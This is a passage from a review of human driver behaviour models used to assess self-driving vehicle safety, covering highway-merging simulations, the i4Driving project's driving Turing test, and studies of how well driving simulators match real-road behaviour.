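The experiment left out steering and right of way, both of which matter on a real slip road. *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework* (Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov, 2025) includes both in its simulations. One car approaches at 100 km/h while another, 20 to 40 m ahead in the merge lane, travels 20 to 40 km/h slower. The merging driver has a slightly lower risk threshold because the other driver has right of way.

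The modelled drivers can now also tell from a car's heading that it is changing lanes. Before a merging car turns, the modelled driver on the motorway expects a lane change to become more likely as the merge lane runs out.

The researchers ran 900 simulations, 100 for each combination of gap and speed difference. They compared which driver went first in these simulations with the results of an earlier driving simulator study by Baumann and colleagues. In both, the merging driver went first more often when the gap was larger and the speed difference smaller. But how often the merging driver went first differed substantially between the model and the people in three of the nine combinations. Relative to the gap, the speed difference had about three times as much effect among people as in the model. The earlier model also gave speed too little weight, so the fault may lie in how the modelled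 drivers form their beliefs.

When the merging car went second, it crossed the line about 3.4 m behind the other car on average, and the safety margin then grew. Real drivers also accept short gaps and let them grow afterwards, and nobody had programmed the model to do this. But 3.4 m is very short for a motorway, and the researchers checked only the general pattern against real traffic. They adjusted some parameters by hand until the behaviour looked right, without any formal fitting.

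Baumann and colleagues asked drivers for a single decision, with no second person responding, so the comparison cannot show whether the model reproduces the negotiation between drivers correctly. Siebinga and colleagues say suitable recordings are scarce because real merges usually involve more than two cars. Two linked simulators with steering could provide the missing data.

De Roodt's (2025) master's thesis, *Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions*, extended the model to voluntary lane changes. A driver who acts only when risk gets too high would wait behind a lorry until the gap became uncomfortable. De Roodt therefore added a second trigger that makes the driver replan when the next lane offers an advantage. The thesis reports a good match with recorded lane changes, including differences in how drivers carry out each manoeuvre.

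### Can people tell a model from a human driver?

Researchers in the i4Driving project planned a version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. According to Sievers (2023), in *Better traffic simulation will improve safety assessment of self-driving vehicles*, they wanted to know whether people notice a difference when a model drives them or when it controls another car. Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, report a test in which the model controls another car.

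The i4Driving model starts from lane-change rules that produce realistic traffic flow and never cause a collision. Its developers added social pressure, so a driver with someone close behind may speed up or move over. They also limited the modelled driver's attention. When driving demands more attention than the driver has, the driver perceives distances and speeds late and inaccurately.

The model divides the driver's attention between areas around the car. Suppose that at each step a driver looking ahead has a 10% chance of switching to the mirrors, and a driver looking in the mirrors has a 40% chance of switching back. In the long run, this driver spends 80% of the time looking ahead and 20% looking in the mirrors, so they notice changes behind the car later than changes in front.

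Thirty people drove a simulator at the Technical University of Munich and met a pink car in three motorway scenarios:

- The pink car joined from a slip road just ahead of the participant.
- The participant followed the pink car as it caught up with a lorry and overtook it.
- The participant and the pink car had to swap lanes before the motorway split.

Either the model or a confederate of the researchers, using a second simulator in another room, controlled the pink car. Participants met each kind of driver three times in a row in each scenario and described aloud what they noticed. They then rated the pink car from 1 to 7 on realism, predictability, safety and aggressiveness.

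Participants rated the model as less realistic and less predictable than the human driver in all three scenarios. Overall, both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Participants also rated the model as less safe in the slip-road and lane-swap scenarios, and as more aggressive in the lane swap.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people could not reliably tell the two apart. They reached this conclusion by counting realism ratings of 1 to 3 as judgements of "model" and 5 to 7 as "human", and leaving out ratings of 4. By this rule, 105 of 156 judgements (67.3%) were correct.

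With an accuracy of 67.3%, individual judgements were often wrong, but the result is well above chance. Guessing would give 78 correct judgements on average, and more than 90 in only about one in 40 such experiments. Each person gave up to six ratings, so the judgements are not fully independent, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The published table also seems to have its labels the wrong way round. As printed, it has 48 judgements of the model and 108 of the human. But 30 people rated each of them once in three scenarios, so neither can have more than 90. If the rows and columns are swapped, the totals are possible:

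| Who was driving | Judged to be the model | Judged to be human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| i4Driving model | 37 | 40 | 77 |
| Human | 11 | 68 | 79 |

Swapping the table's labels changes the meaning of the results but not the accuracy. In the printed table, people judged the human unrealistic 40 times, slightly more often than the model, which would be strange because the same participants rated the human as clearly more realistic. With the labels swapped, the model passed as human in 52% of judgements and the human in 86%, which fits the ratings.

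The realism score for human drivers is also a fairer target for a driver model than 100%, because even a real person's driving seemed unrealistic in 14% of judgements.

The researchers told participants that computers controlled all the cars, and revealed only at the end that there had been a human driver, so no one had to guess who was driving. A participant could find the pink car's driving perfectly realistic and still be sure that a computer controlled it. The experiment therefore measured how realistic the driving looked, which may be more useful to a developer than whether people can tell a human driver from a computer.

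### Faults in the model and faults in the test

The spoken comments show what put people off. Tang and colleagues traced many of the complaints to the experiment itself.

| Complaint about the model | People (of 30) | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slip road: failed to merge, then drove on the shoulder or vanished | 15 | The model ignores cars behind when it looks for a gap, and the software had no way to handle a failed merge |
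| Slip road: drove too fast | 12 | The researchers raised its speed so that the two cars would meet |
| Lorry: accelerated hard and broke the speed limit | 26 | It had to catch the lorry within a limited time |
| Lorry: overtook too slowly | 17 | Its randomly chosen preferred speed could be barely above the lorry's |
| Lorry: drove off-centre in its lane | 5 | Data reached the simulator late |
| Lane swap: cut in sharply | 16 | The default settings may be too aggressive, and the modelled driver may perceive the gap too late |
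| Lane swap: drove alongside for too long | 9 | The model does not anticipate or cooperate with a driver in the next lane |
| Lane swap: ignored the participant's indicator | 8 | The simulator did not send indicator signals to the model |

The failed merges happened when participants sped up to stop the pink car from getting in. A replay might never have exposed this fault, so it helps to have a person in the other car. Some participants praised the model, for example when it merged successfully or slowed down to let them in.

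The experiment's set-up caused the most common complaint, which was about hard acceleration behind the lorry. If the human driver did not have to meet the same demands, part of the difference in realism ratings also comes from the set-up. However, the complaints do not translate directly into ratings, because the model got its highest average realism score, 4.03 out of 7, in the lorry scenario, where 26 of the 30 people made this complaint.

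How much each fault matters also depends on how a developer wants to use the model. Tang and colleagues note that indicators matter less in a simulation where the model controls every car. But a car that cannot handle a blocked merge would be a problem in any simulation with busy slip roads.

### What i4Driving delivered

The i4Driving project started in October 2022 and ran for three and a half years, according to CCAM Partnership's *i4Driving project* page. It produced an extendable library of driver models that adds human limitations to older, collision-free models, along with methods for calibrating and testing them. One method, sensitivity analysis, varies a model's parameters to find which ones affect the results most.

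The public results in CORDIS's *Integrated 4D driver modelling under uncertainty* also include data from field experiments, tools for converting traffic scenarios between formats, and software that makes a scenario more dangerous by changing the movements of the other cars. These could help developers who don't use the i4Driving model.

The i4Driving project ran experiments on four driving simulators. Participants drove through long sequences of traffic instead of one staged event, so that researchers could see how the same person drives in many situations (CORDIS). Researchers in Munich also planned test-track experiments, first to develop the model and later to calibrate and validate it (TUM, *i4Driving*). In another session, filmed in Linköping in November 2025, observers tried to tell real driving from simulated driving. *Can observers tell human driving from modelled driving?* (Digital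 Mobility Lab, 2025) describes the test but gives no results.

The Munich test offers little support for the project's main aim of using the model as a human safety baseline, because people rated how the model drove in ordinary motorway traffic, not how well it avoided crashes. The CCAM Partnership's summary lists the methods for setting such a baseline but gives no figures for how closely the model matches human reactions in emergencies.

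### Do people drive the same way on a real road?

People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, feel little or no force when they brake, and may suspect that something is about to happen. *Beyond Basics* describes two ways in which their behaviour can still be valid. With absolute validity, a measure such as speed has the same value in the simulator and on the road. With relative validity, the values differ, but a change in conditions has the same effect on both.

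For example, drivers might keep a headway of 2 seconds on a dry road and 2.5 seconds in rain, but 1.5 and 2 seconds in the same conditions in a simulator. The simulator would then have relative validity for the effect of rain, because rain adds half a second in both settings. A developer could use it to study how rain changes headway, but a model calibrated on its data would follow too closely.

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covered 44 studies that compared simulated driving with real driving. About half found one of the two kinds of validity, and a third produced non-valid results. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid.

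Simulators are particularly weak at reproducing real braking. *Comparison of driver braking responses in a high-fidelity simulator* reports that average responses were often almost the same in the simulator and on a test track, but drivers braked differently from the first touch of the pedal. Telling drivers to brake normally or hard made little difference in the simulator. Missing motion is one likely reason, since drivers who cannot feel the car slowing have to judge it by eye. Some people's deceleration in a simulator keeps rising and falling as they stop, even after weeks of practice (*Affording Realistic Stopping Behavior*).

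*Are you used to it yet* reports that after five or six practice stops in a simulator that did not move, drivers braked almost as they do in a real car, though the effect soon wore off. In studies of emergencies, however, practising braking in the same situation also removes the surprise.

Repeating an emergency also changes how people respond. *Driver behaviour in unexpected critical events and in repeated exposures* found that drivers mostly steered the same way when an event was repeated, but notes that braking generally changes. In another simulator study, the benefit of a collision warning depended strongly on whether drivers had already experienced the event (*Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*). Showing each driver only one emergency, as Johnson and colleagues did in Leeds, keeps the event unexpected but yields only one response per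 driver, or 64 in their study.

Steering can also differ between the simulator and the road. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, truck drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road. A lane-keeping model fitted to the simulator data would produce too many lane departures in real traffic.

Even when a simulated car follows the same path as a real one, the driver may be using the steering wheel differently. Markkula, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Using Driver Control Models to Understand and Evaluate Behavioral Validity*, therefore suggest fitting a driver model to data from both and comparing the parameters. They had eight professional test drivers steer around cones on snow in northern Sweden and then do the same in the Leeds simulator, sometimes with its motion or steering feedback switched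 off. The fitted parameters changed in some recurring ways when these cues were missing. A developer could use such changes to correct a model calibrated in a simulator, if the same corrections worked for other drivers and tasks.

For the merging experiments, the lack of danger may matter more than the lack of motion. People collided in about one merge in 35, far more often than on real roads. The comparison is unfair because every merge began on a collision course and neither driver had right of way. But a crash meant only a 20-second wait, so some drivers may have held their speed for longer than they would have dared to on a road. The communication-based model reproduces the collision rate almost exactly, but that rate is much less likely to carry over to real traffic than the finding that the car in front usually goes first.
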